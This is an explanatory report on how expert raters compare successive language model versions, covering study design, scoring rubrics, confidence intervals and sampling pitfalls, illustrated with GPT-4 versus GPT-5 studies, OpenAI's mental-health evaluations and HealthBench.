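# How experts compare successive versions of a language model: study design, scoring rubrics and mixed-effects analysis

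## What a version comparison by expert raters is

A version comparison by expert raters is a study in which people with professional training, such as doctors, teachers, lawyers or linguists, compare two releases of the same language model. A language model is a program, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Both releases get the same prompts, and the raters score each reply on a list of qualities. The researchers then work out whether the newer release scored higher, by how much, and whether chance could explain the difference.

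The practice is recent. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, searched for studies in which people graded a model's answers about health. They found 71 by July 2025, none from before 2023, and all but one covered ChatGPT. Only some of these studies compared versions, but they share a method and a small set of terms.

### The parts of a study

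A *version* is one release or configuration of a model that researchers compare with another from the same line, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, or GPT-4o with and without its Deep Research mode. A *task* is the prompt, question or case that every version receives. An *output* is a single text that a version produces for a task. Tasks and outputs need separate names because a model usually writes different texts when it gets the same prompt twice.

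An *expert rater* is a person with professional training in the task's field who scores outputs. Raters work from a *rubric*, a written set of criteria with a scale or points attached, and each *criterion* in it is one quality that they score separately, such as accuracy or clarity. A single score, from one rater for one output on one criterion, is a *criterion-level rating*. It makes up one row of the data:

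| Rater | Task | Version | Output | Criterion | Score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | Case A | Older | Older, run 1 | Accuracy | 3 |
| Clinician 1 | Case A | Newer | Newer, run 1 | Accuracy | 4 |
| Clinician 1 | Case A | Older | Older, run 1 | Clarity | 4 |
| Clinician 1 | Case A | Newer | Newer, run 1 | Clarity | 4 |
| Clinician 2 | Case A | Older | Older, run 1 | Accuracy | 4 |
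| Clinician 2 | Case A | Newer | Newer, run 1 | Accuracy | 4 |

(The scores are invented.) The researchers use such a table to find the *version effect*, the average difference in score between the two versions over a stated set of tasks, criteria and raters.

Even a small version comparison produces many scores. In an early comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, Deiana, Dettori and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, asked both versions 11 questions from a World Health Organization list of myths about vaccination. Two specialists scored every answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, clarity and exhaustiveness, giving 132 scores in all. One rater's average rose from 3.18 for GPT-3.5 to 3.61 for GPT-4, and the other's from 3.30 to 3.58. The 132 scores are less evidence than their number suggests, because they are based on 22 answers (own calculation) and the opinions of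 two people.

### Why researchers ask specialists

Most professional writing has no answer key of the kind that lets a program mark a multiple-choice exam. Two doctors can send the same patient different replies and both be right, which is why *MedRealMM* (2026), a test of models on Chinese online medical consultations, does not score an answer by its similarity to the reply from the patient's own doctor. Yang and colleagues argue that, across health care, matching answers to predefined correct ones allows an objective comparison but misses much of whether the advice fits its context and whether anyone could use it. Trained readers therefore have to judge the answers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with systems that answer questions about scholarly work, describes how such readers go beyond a simple accuracy check by comparing claims with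 the source material, testing for technical precision and considering whether the reasoning is coherent.

The people who will use the answers are good judges of some qualities, such as whether a patient leaflet is easy to follow, but relying on them to judge accuracy can go badly wrong. The lay participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated AI answers of low accuracy as highly as answers from doctors. The AI answers' average rating was slightly higher, but chance could explain the difference.

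A second alternative is to have another model do the grading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tried this on tasks from 44 occupations. Its main method was the *pairwise comparison*, a judgement of which of two outputs for the same task is better. Experts made these judgements, often weighing structure, style and relevance along with correctness. An automated grader trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other. The grader is far cheaper, but *GDPval* still recommends human experts and treats the grader as an experimental proxy. Expert judgements take the place of an answer key, but the 71% agreement rate shows that they are less consistent than one.

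### Four statistical ideas

Suppose six clinicians each score two answers for accuracy, one from the older version and one from the newer. Subtract the older answer's score from the newer one's for each clinician, and let the results be 1, 0, 2, 2, 1 and 1. (These scores are invented too, and the figures worked out from them are own calculations.)

The *mean difference* is the average of the six differences, 7/6 or 1.17 points. Subtracting within each rater first cancels out harshness, because a harsh rater is harsh on both answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends comparing two models on a set of questions by using the difference on each question rather than two overall averages.

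Another six clinicians would have produced a somewhat different mean difference. The *standard error* estimates how much that mean would typically vary between such panels. Here it is the standard deviation of the six differences (a measure of their spread, 0.75) divided by the square root of the number of raters, so 0.75/√6 ≈ 0.31. Four times as many raters would roughly halve it.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends a set number of standard errors on either side of the estimate. That number is 2.57 for six raters and falls towards 2 as the panel grows. The interval here runs from 0.38 to 1.96 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain it as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Over many valid uses of the procedure,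 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

The *p-value* is calculated under an assumption, usually that the true difference is zero. The mean difference divided by its standard error, called the *t-value*, is 3.80. If the true difference were zero and every other assumption were correct, a t-value at least that far from zero would occur about 1.3% of the time, so p = 0.013. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less.

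People often misread the p-value. Its calculation assumes that the two versions are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are. A large p-value doesn't show that they are equal either; Greenland and colleagues point out that the same data would be unsurprising under many other hypotheses. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such mistakes in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods.

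### A small study in full: GPT-4 and GPT-5

*Capabilities of GPT-5 across critical domains* (Georgiou, 2025) compares GPT-4 with GPT-5 in five domains. The study is small, and Georgiou submitted it on 16 August 2025, only nine days after OpenAI released GPT-5. It is useful here because it reports an estimate for every criterion, so readers can check the conclusions against the numbers.

Each domain had one prompt, and the raters saw one output per version:

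- a 75-minute lesson plan on theories of second language acquisition, for a master's course;
- an assessment of an assignment about teaching English sounds to Greek speakers, using a rubric that came with the prompt;
- diagnostic guidance on developmental language disorders;
- a 1,000-word introduction to a research paper on how Cypriot Greek speakers perceive English vowels;
- an explanation of why some languages are considered "more beautiful" or "more logical" than others, which served as the test of ethical reasoning.

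Twenty experts scored the texts. Fourteen were linguists, who covered every domain except diagnosis, and six were clinicians working in communication disorders and related areas, who covered only diagnosis. All held academic roles and already knew ChatGPT. They received the 29 criteria in advance, each with a one-line explanation. "Safety awareness", for example, meant avoiding harmful, misleading or high-risk advice. They rated how far they agreed that a text met each criterion, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They knew that ChatGPT had produced the texts but not which version had produced each one, and they saw the texts in random order. If nobody skipped a question, the study has 716 ratings of ten texts (own calculation).

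Georgiou analysed each domain with a mixed-effects model, a regression that here allows for some raters giving higher scores overall than others. Georgiou then tested the two versions against each other on each criterion separately, and the table gives the results. Each estimate is GPT-4's score minus GPT-5's, so a negative number means GPT-5 scored higher.

| Domain (standard error) | Criterion | GPT-4 minus GPT-5 | t | p |
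|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan (0.19) | Alignment with learning objectives | −0.79 | −4.02 | 0.01 |
| | Structure and sequencing | −1.00 | −5.11 | <0.01 |
| | Content quality and accuracy | −1.07 | −5.48 | <0.001 |
| | Pedagogical soundness | −0.71 | −3.65 | 0.02 |
| | Creativity and engagement | −1.57 | −8.03 | <0.001 |
| | Clarity and practicality | 0.86 | 4.38 | <0.01 |
| Assessment (0.19) | Validity | 0.21 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
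| | Clarity of scoring rationale | −0.07 | −0.38 | 1.00 |
| | Level appropriateness | −0.14 | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| | Depth and breadth of evaluation | −0.64 | −3.42 | 0.03 |
| | Feedback potential | −0.21 | −1.14 | 0.98 |
| Clinical diagnosis (0.34) | Accuracy | −1.17 | −3.46 | 0.04 |
| | Relevance | −1.17 | −3.44 | 0.05 |
| | Clarity of reasoning | −1.50 | −4.45 | <0.01 |
| | Comprehensiveness | −1.50 | −4.45 | <0.01 |
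| | Safety awareness | −1.17 | −3.46 | 0.04 |
| | Adaptability | −2.00 | −5.93 | <0.001 |
| Research (0.22) | Relevance | −1.07 | −4.91 | <0.01 |
| | Depth of analysis | −0.79 | −3.60 | 0.02 |
| | Accuracy | −1.57 | −7.21 | <0.001 |
| | Originality | −0.79 | −3.60 | 0.02 |
| | Clarity and structure | −1.07 | −4.91 | <0.01 |
| | Evidence use | −0.93 | −4.26 | <0.01 |
| Ethics (0.19) | Bias avoidance | −0.93 | −5.00 | <0.01 |
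| | Respectfulness | −0.79 | −4.23 | <0.01 |
| | Transparency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| | Fairness | −0.71 | −3.84 | 0.01 |
| | Harm minimization | −0.86 | −4.61 | <0.01 |
| | Ethical awareness | −0.79 | −4.23 | <0.01 |

Georgiou concludes that GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4 in four of the five domains, with the largest gain in diagnosis. In the fifth, assessment, the two versions "performed equally well", which Georgiou takes as a sign of a possible plateau in grading work.

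The paper reports significant differences on every criterion in diagnosis and research. In ethics it reports them on every criterion except transparency, and in assessment only on depth and breadth. For lesson plans it names clarity and practicality as the only exception, although the table shows GPT-4 ahead there by 0.86 points. It concludes that GPT-5 is "a qualitative step forward in creativity, reasoning, and domain-specific adaptability" and, with human oversight, may be closer than earlier versions to practical use in sensitive fields. Georgiou acknowledges as limitations that the group of raters was small and specialised and that the constrained scenarios may not match real use.

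### How large such studies usually are

Twenty raters is a large panel for this field, and five tasks is a short list. Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, reviewed eight studies of answers about this keyhole operation on the hip joint. The studies used 10 to 30 questions and 2 to 10 raters, and six had only two raters. In one study, three surgeons scored GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the same 12 questions. Nine of GPT-3.5's answers and 11 of GPT-4's met the review's threshold for acceptable accuracy, so the apparent improvement was a difference of only two answers. Ramadanov and colleagues rated all eight studies at high risk of bias because nobody had selected the questions systematically, and in two studies ChatGPT had written them.

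Wider reviews found much the same. The panels that Yang and colleagues examined generally had five members or fewer. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 earlier health studies and found that most had scored 100 outputs or fewer with 20 raters or fewer. Studies with more outputs tended to have fewer raters, presumably because specialists' time is scarce. In *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0*, for example, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) had two clinicians score both versions' answers to 487 questions about COVID-19. GDPval avoided this trade-off between outputs and raters by using more expert time. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model (own calculation),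 and each took over an hour on average.

### From scores to "the new version is better"

Researchers run such a study to draw a conclusion about the model versions from ten particular texts. If experts gave the newer version's outputs higher scores, the researchers infer that the newer version is better at this work. That inference needs at least four premises.

1. **Tasks.** The tasks represent the work, and the outputs represent what each version usually produces. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the broader universe of similar ones, and warns that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly in the wider sense. Adding raters does not help here. A thousand linguists could settle which of two lesson plans is better and still leave open which version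 writes better lesson plans.

2. **Criteria.** Higher scores on the rubric mean better work, and any average over criteria weights them as a user would. In Georgiou's lesson plans GPT-5 led on creativity by 1.57 points and GPT-4 led on clarity and practicality by 0.86. A teacher with ten minutes to prepare might reasonably prefer the older version's plan.

3. **Raters.** Other qualified people would score the outputs in much the same way, and the scores reflect the texts and not what the raters believe about the versions. The two specialists in the vaccination study knew which version had written each answer. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (2026) the experts did not know. They gave GPT-5's explanations an average of 3.38 and GPT-4o's 2.93, and the analysis detected no difference between raters in the size of that gap.

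4. **Statistics.** The analysis matches the way the data arose, so that its standard errors and p-values mean what they normally mean. Ratings from one person, or of one text, tend to resemble each other, and a calculation that treats them as unrelated will usually overstate how much the study has learned. The premise also covers the researchers' own choices. As Greenland and colleagues note, a p-value can be small because the versions differ, or because someone picked that result to present for its small p-value.

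## Choosing the versions, tasks and outputs to compare

Researchers comparing two versions of a model first have to identify each one by more than its product name, because companies update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test scores for two releases of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model, dated 15 August and 3 October 2025, which most users knew simply as "GPT-5". On a set of difficult conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, 27% of the August release's answers followed OpenAI's rules, compared with more than 90% of the October release's.

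### What counts as a version

A dated snapshot, which is a copy of the model that the company has frozen and labelled, is the easiest version to identify exactly. Researchers access it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own program send the prompt and choose the settings.

A chat product such as ChatGPT can combine a model with a system prompt (instructions the company places before the user's message), tools such as web search, and a reasoning setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. It can also include a router, a program that decides which of several models will answer. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its likely complexity, the tools it needs and what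 the user explicitly asks for. The same prompt might therefore reach different models on different days.

Routing can even mix up the versions under comparison. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT now moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer models. A researcher who selects GPT-4o in the app and types a message about suicide may therefore score another model's answer as GPT-4o's.

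What a difference in scores can tell researchers depends on what they held constant:

| Comparison | What can explain a difference beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Two snapshots through an API, with the same prompts, tools and settings | The model |
| Two chat products with their default settings | The whole package |
| One snapshot with and without web search | The search tool |
| An older snapshot without search and a newer one with it | The model, the tool or both |

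A school deciding whether to pay for the new ChatGPT needs to compare packages, because its teachers will use the whole package. But a difference between packages can't be credited to the model alone. Researchers who want to know how much the model and search each contribute can test both snapshots with and without search, which gives four combinations.

Georgiou describes GPT-5's router but does not report which snapshots wrote the texts, whether they came from the app or an API, or what settings were used. It is also unclear which model "GPT-4" was. Georgiou calls the older model GPT-4o in one sentence about the clinical texts. Hamrin Senorski, Piussi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4 outperforms junior expert physical therapists in sports medicine rehabilitation*, report that GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT by 30 April 2025, more than three months before GPT-5 came out. If Georgiou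 used the app in August 2025, the older texts probably came from GPT-4o.

A few lines in a methods section would prevent this kind of doubt. They should cover:

- the exact model name, with its date if it has one, and the day of each run;
- the access route, and any router or memory of earlier chats;
- the full prompt and, where the researchers control it, the system prompt;
- the tools, reasoning setting, length limit and any setting for randomness;
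- how many outputs the researchers generated for each task, and how they chose the ones that raters saw.

Hamrin Senorski and colleagues print their prompts in full, including length limits, so others can test a later version with the same prompts. The rule for choosing outputs matters because if a researcher generates three lesson plans and shows raters only the best one, the ratings measure the best of three rather than a typical plan.

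### Why tasks and outputs are samples

Georgiou compared one lesson plan from GPT-5 with one from GPT-4, both on the same topic. This is arguably too little evidence to conclude that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4 in lesson planning.

1. A claim about lesson planning covers plans that nobody in the study saw, both plans on other topics and the plans that each version would write if someone sent the same prompt again.
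2. Those unseen plans vary in quality. A version may be better at some topics than others, and it writes a different text on each run.
3. The raters scored one plan per version. Their scores reflect the version, but also the topic and the luck of that run.
4. More raters would only score the same two plans more precisely.
5. The study therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 is better at lesson plans or happened to write the better one this time.

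In symbols, the average difference D between the scores of two outputs is

D = V + T + O + R

where V is the version effect over all the tasks that the claim covers, T is how far this task departs from that average, O is the difference in luck between the two outputs, and R is the error that comes from using these raters and not others. Extra raters shrink R and leave T and O as they were.

O can be large. Suppose two versions are equally good at lesson plans on average, each version's plans vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and enough experts score them to make R negligible. One plan from each version would still differ by at least 0.79 points, GPT-5's lead on alignment with learning objectives, in about 26% of such studies. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, this would happen in about 0.5% of them. The standard deviations are invented, and the percentages are this report's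 own calculations, which assume a normal distribution. Georgiou's data include only one plan per version, so we can't tell from them which standard deviation is more realistic.

Georgiou notes that GPT-4's research introduction contained a factual error about the Greek alphabet, and GPT-5 scored 1.57 points higher on accuracy for that task. The gap reflects GPT-4's usual performance if it makes such an error in nine introductions out of ten, but an unrepresentative output if it does so in only one out of ten. Running the prompt another ten times would have largely settled which was the case.

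### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists encountered this problem in studies that used words. In the post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012), Thom Baguley credits Edmund Coleman with raising it in 1964 and Herbert Clark with making it widely known. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised researchers who treated their participants as a sample of people but the words they tested as the only words of interest, and then drew conclusions about language in general.

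*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the mistake with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-scanning paper. The first is that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second is that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, although it covers thousands of words that no participant saw.

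Social psychologists often use a few photographs to represent a whole group of people, and had already received several warnings about this before 2012. That year, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny) showed that ignoring the variation among stimuli can seriously bias the results, and proposed mixed-effects models that treat both participants and stimuli as samples.

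Adding participants can make the false confidence worse. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate variation among stimuli and compared the usual analysis with one that allowed for this variation. Allowing for it cut the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. A version comparison with 20 raters and one output per version in each domain is a more extreme case of many people and few stimuli.

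Tasks and outputs raise somewhat different problems, though. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, are mainly concerned with experiments in which each condition has a single stimulus of its own, as each version has its own output. Any peculiarity of the stimulus then can't be separated from the effect of the condition, and they argue that the sample size is in effect one, however many people take part. They set aside experiments in which every condition uses the same stimulus, as when both versions get the same task prompt. The shared stimulus can't explain a difference between conditions, although the result may not carry over to other stimuli.

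Their best example comes from research on child witnesses. Several teams had shown mock jurors a video of a child or an adult giving the same scripted testimony. Some found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible and some found no difference. Most had used only one child and one adult. When Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had roughly an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so studies of one child and one adult could easily disagree.

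Wells and Windschitl also suggest checking for the problem by replacing the name of the category with the name of the example. "People give directions to men more readily than to women" becomes "people give directions to Frank more readily than to Judy". For Georgiou's study, "GPT-5 plans lessons better" becomes "linguists preferred this plan to that one".

### Using more outputs without more raters

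One of Clark's suggestions was to give each participant a different random sample of words. Baguley explains that the analysis then includes variation among words as well as among people. Westfall and colleagues likewise find the ordinary analysis appropriate when every participant has a completely separate set of stimuli.

Version comparisons can cover more topics by giving experts different texts. Georgiou's 14 linguists all read the same two lesson plans. If each had read a different pair, on a different topic, the study would have covered 14 pairs in about the same time. But no two linguists would have scored the same text, so nobody could have checked how far they agreed. Giving each pair to two linguists would allow that check and still cover seven topics.

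Running the same prompt several times also helps, as in GDPval, which used three outputs per task. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which compared OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4 and with doctors, used three GPT-4 attempts from an earlier study and grouped them under a single "individual" because runs of the same model are not independent. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance variation in the outputs, but they don't show how the model would perform on other tasks. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* similarly calculates that when all participants see the same few stimuli, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling.

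Georgiou's five domains together are better evidence than any one alone, because each has its own task and outputs. Averaged over the criteria, GPT-5 led by 0.71 points in lesson plans, 0.17 in assessment, 1.42 in diagnosis, 1.04 in research and 0.67 in ethics. Treating these as five observations gives a mean lead of 0.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.38 (own calculations). This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 tends to write better texts on tasks like these, provided that Georgiou's choice of tasks didn't happen to favour it. It can't support a separate claim about lesson planning, because Georgiou compared only one pair of lesson plans.

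### When the tasks are not a sample

Sometimes researchers care only about particular tasks and don't want to generalise beyond them. Baguley accepts this for some applied research, where the aim may be to learn how people respond to one set of materials. Westfall and colleagues make a similar exception for stimuli that make up the whole population of interest. The 11 vaccination myths that Deiana and colleagues put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could qualify if a health agency wanted answers to only those myths, but not if it wanted to know how ChatGPT handles vaccine misinformation in general.

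Outputs can vary even when the list of tasks is fixed. If an agency lets the public put the questions to ChatGPT, people will get answers that no rater has scored. The outputs are fixed only if the agency generates each answer once, has experts check it and publishes that text. The public then reads only the checked text, so it doesn't matter what the version might have written on another run.

Baguley allows two more exceptions. The first is a single counterexample to a strong claim. One dangerous answer refutes the claim that a version never gives dangerous advice, though it can't show that the newer version gives such advice less often. The second is variation too small to matter in practice, as with bars of the same mass-produced chocolate. A version that gives nearly the same short answer every time might come close to that, but researchers would need several runs to find out.

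Other critics agree that one stimulus is too few but question the use of a random sample. Researchers usually choose their stimuli by hand, and *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes this process in psychology as typically unsystematic and undocumented. Simonsohn, who co-wrote that paper, argues in *Stimulus Plots* (2025) that five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough in many experiments, and that researchers should check whether those stimuli give consistent results. An average can hide large differences between stimuli. In one of his examples, an experiment on how people choose partners for a task, participants chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in another, which looks like no effect. But pose made a statistically significant difference for about half the individual photographs, and for one of them the rate was 47% in one pose and 13% in the other.

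Simonsohn writes about experiments that test an explanation, where the main danger is a stimulus that produces the predicted effect for some other reason. A version comparison usually measures how much better the new version is at some kind of work, so it still needs tasks that resemble that work. His advice to show each task's result also applies, because an average gain of half a point could mean a small improvement on every task or a large one on a few, and a user would want to know which.

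### Choosing tasks on which the old version failed

Testing a new version only on the questions the old one got wrong almost guarantees an apparent improvement, even if the new version is no better.

Take a version that answers 20 questions. Ten are hard for it, and its answers to them score 1 or 2 with equal probability. On the other ten, its answers score 2 or 3 with equal probability. Researchers now pick out every question on which it scored 1. There will be about five, with an average of exactly 1. If they run *the same version* on those questions again, about half the new answers will score 2, and the average will rise to about 1.5. If they run a new version that is truly better by 0.3 points on every question, they will see an average of about 1.8. The apparent gain is 0.8 points, and 0.5 of it comes from the selection. (The numbers are invented.)

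This is *regression to the mean*. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as real weakness, and the bad luck tends not to repeat. Researchers can remove this effect by generating fresh answers from the old version and having raters score them alongside the new version's answers. The comparison would still favor the new version, because questions on which the old version is weak leave plenty of room for improvement and exclude tasks on which the new version may have become worse. Only a broader set of tasks can correct for that bias.

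In the main study by Hamrin Senorski and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 53 questions about sports injuries and rehabilitation, with separate answers for patients, physical therapists and expert therapists. Three senior specialists rated the answers' quality from 0 to 4. The team later took the five with the lowest average ratings, put the same questions to GPT-4o with the same instructions, and asked the specialists to rate the new answers without knowing their source. The average rating rose from 1.6 to about 2.7 (own calculation).

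The paper doesn't report new ratings of GPT-4's answers, so it apparently compares GPT-4o's new ratings with GPT-4's old ones. It also doesn't report any new answers from GPT-4, which ChatGPT no longer offered. GPT-4's average over all 53 questions was about 2.8 for both patients and physical therapists, so GPT-4o did about as well on these five questions as GPT-4 had done on the whole set. If GPT-4's five low ratings had been entirely bad luck, it would have risen to the same level on a second attempt. Bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since some questions are surely harder than others, but we can't tell from the ratings how much of the gain came from the newer model.

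The three specialists also chose between the old and new answers, and all of them preferred GPT-4o's on all five questions. This is better evidence, because they judged GPT-4's answers afresh, so a harsh first rating can't explain the result. But the GPT-4 answers were still some of its worst, while GPT-4o's had not been selected for being bad. The follow-up shows that GPT-4o could improve on five poor answers, but not how the two versions compare on the other questions.

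### OpenAI's comparison of sensitive conversations

OpenAI reported a much larger comparison in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new GPT-5 with earlier models by judging whether each of more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress was desirable or undesirable. The new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms (n = 677), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (n = 630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on AI (n = 507). The three sample sizes add up to 1,814 (own calculation), so they apparently count responses, not conversations. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

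With hundreds of responses on each topic, one unusually good output can't determine the result as it could in Georgiou's study. But OpenAI says it chose conversations that were highly likely to draw undesired responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It doesn't report which model's failures guided the selection. If GPT-4o's failures did, part of the reduction in undesired responses could be regression to the mean, unless OpenAI generated new GPT-4o responses for the comparison. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

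The percentages are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not give the rates behind them. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 60 undesired responses per 100 to about 37, or from 5 to about 3. Without the rates, readers cannot tell how many undesired responses the new model avoids or how often it still gives one.

Readers also need the missing rates to judge whether chance could explain the fall. Suppose that half the 677 responses came from each model and that all were independent. A fall from 60% to 37% would be about six times its standard error, which chance is very unlikely to explain. A fall from 5% to 3% would be only 1.3 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce (own calculations). The true rates are probably closer to the high example because OpenAI chose hard cases.

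OpenAI's announcement gives two other sets of figures for the same topics, and it is easy to confuse them with the clinicians' results:

| Topic | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Automated tests: acceptable responses, August to October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
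| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The headline claim of a 65% to 80% reduction comes from the estimates of real use. The clinicians' figures are lower, and their baseline is GPT-4o instead of the August release of GPT-5. The estimates of real use also depend on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers significantly.

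In the automated tests, unacceptable responses fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance (own calculations from the reported rates). These reductions are larger than those the clinicians found, but the baseline and the graders differ, and the conversations may too, so this doesn't show that the automated graders were lenient.

The choice of test cases probably affected the automated results. OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The share of acceptable responses rose by 65 and 47 percentage points on those two tests, while changes in the other 11 categories in the addendum ranged from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of 12.5 (own calculations). The two self-harm categories among those 11 rose by about 6 and 8.5 points. The October update was meant to improve answers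 on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, so it may also have contributed to the gains in all three areas. But without a test on conversations that weren't selected because the old models failed on them, nobody can tell how much of the gain would appear in ordinary conversations.

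## Writing a rubric: criteria, scales and points

The clinicians in OpenAI's comparison of sensitive conversations gave each response a single rating, desirable or undesirable. Most version comparisons collect more detail, using one of three kinds of rubric. Raters can score general criteria such as accuracy on a scale, tick off a checklist written for the task, or mark each error in the text, as professional translation assessors do.

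### One answer, three rubrics

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A model answers: "Avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it raises your risk of bleeding. Take paracetamol instead, up to 6 g a day." The first sentence is right. The second contains a dangerous mistake, because the usual adult maximum is 4 g a day. The answer also fails to warn that a sudden or severe headache in someone on warfarin needs urgent care. (The answer and all its scores are invented.)

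A rater using general criteria might give an answer that recommends an overdose 2 out of 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 5 for clarity, an average of 3.3. The same criteria would fit a question about a knee injury or a tenancy agreement, so researchers can use one short form for many tasks. But a dull, harmless answer could also average 3.3, so researchers can't identify the overdose from the average alone.

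A checklist for this question names what a good answer would contain and what it must avoid:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Says that a sudden or severe headache needs urgent care | 8 | No | 0 |
| Gives a paracetamol dose above the safe maximum | −9 | Yes | −9 |

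The score is the points earned, including negative ones, divided by the maximum positive points:

(8 + 4 + 0 − 9) / (8 + 4 + 8) = 3/20 = 15%

"Met" is confusing in the last row, where it means the answer made the mistake. The denominator excludes negative criteria, so a perfect answer scores 100%, and an answer that makes the dosing error and meets no positive criteria scores −45%.

An assessor who marks errors would underline "6 g", label it a factual error and give it a severity. Translation assessors commonly count 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. On that scheme, the wrong dose and the missing warning would count 5 each, for a total of 10. Anyone can check these marks against the text, which is harder to do with an accuracy score of 2. Omissions are more difficult to mark in an answer to a patient than in a translation, because the assessor has no original to compare it with.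 The assessor must already have decided that the warning belongs in the answer, which amounts to writing part of a checklist.

If a newer version writes the same answer with the right dose, its accuracy score rises from 2 to 5, which raises the average by 1 point, a quarter of the scale's range. The checklist score rises by 45 percentage points, from 15% to 60%, and the error penalty halves. Because the same correction changes the three scores by different amounts, readers can't compare the sizes of version effects between studies that use different kinds of rubric.

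### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench applies the checklist method on a large scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*), or roughly ten per conversation (own calculation). *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and each conversation is scored by the formula above. The overall result is the average over conversations, or zero if that average is negative. Individual conversation scores can stay negative,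 so a harmful answer with a negative score still lowers the average.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets them. OpenAI found that the model's judgements matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors' matched each other's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own work: consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI drew its 525 conversations from 15,079 that physicians wrote. In about a third of them, the physicians were looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also made the conversations that were hardest for its recent models 3.5 times as common. Physicians also wrote the rubrics, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*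 describes the checking as "multi-level physician scoring".

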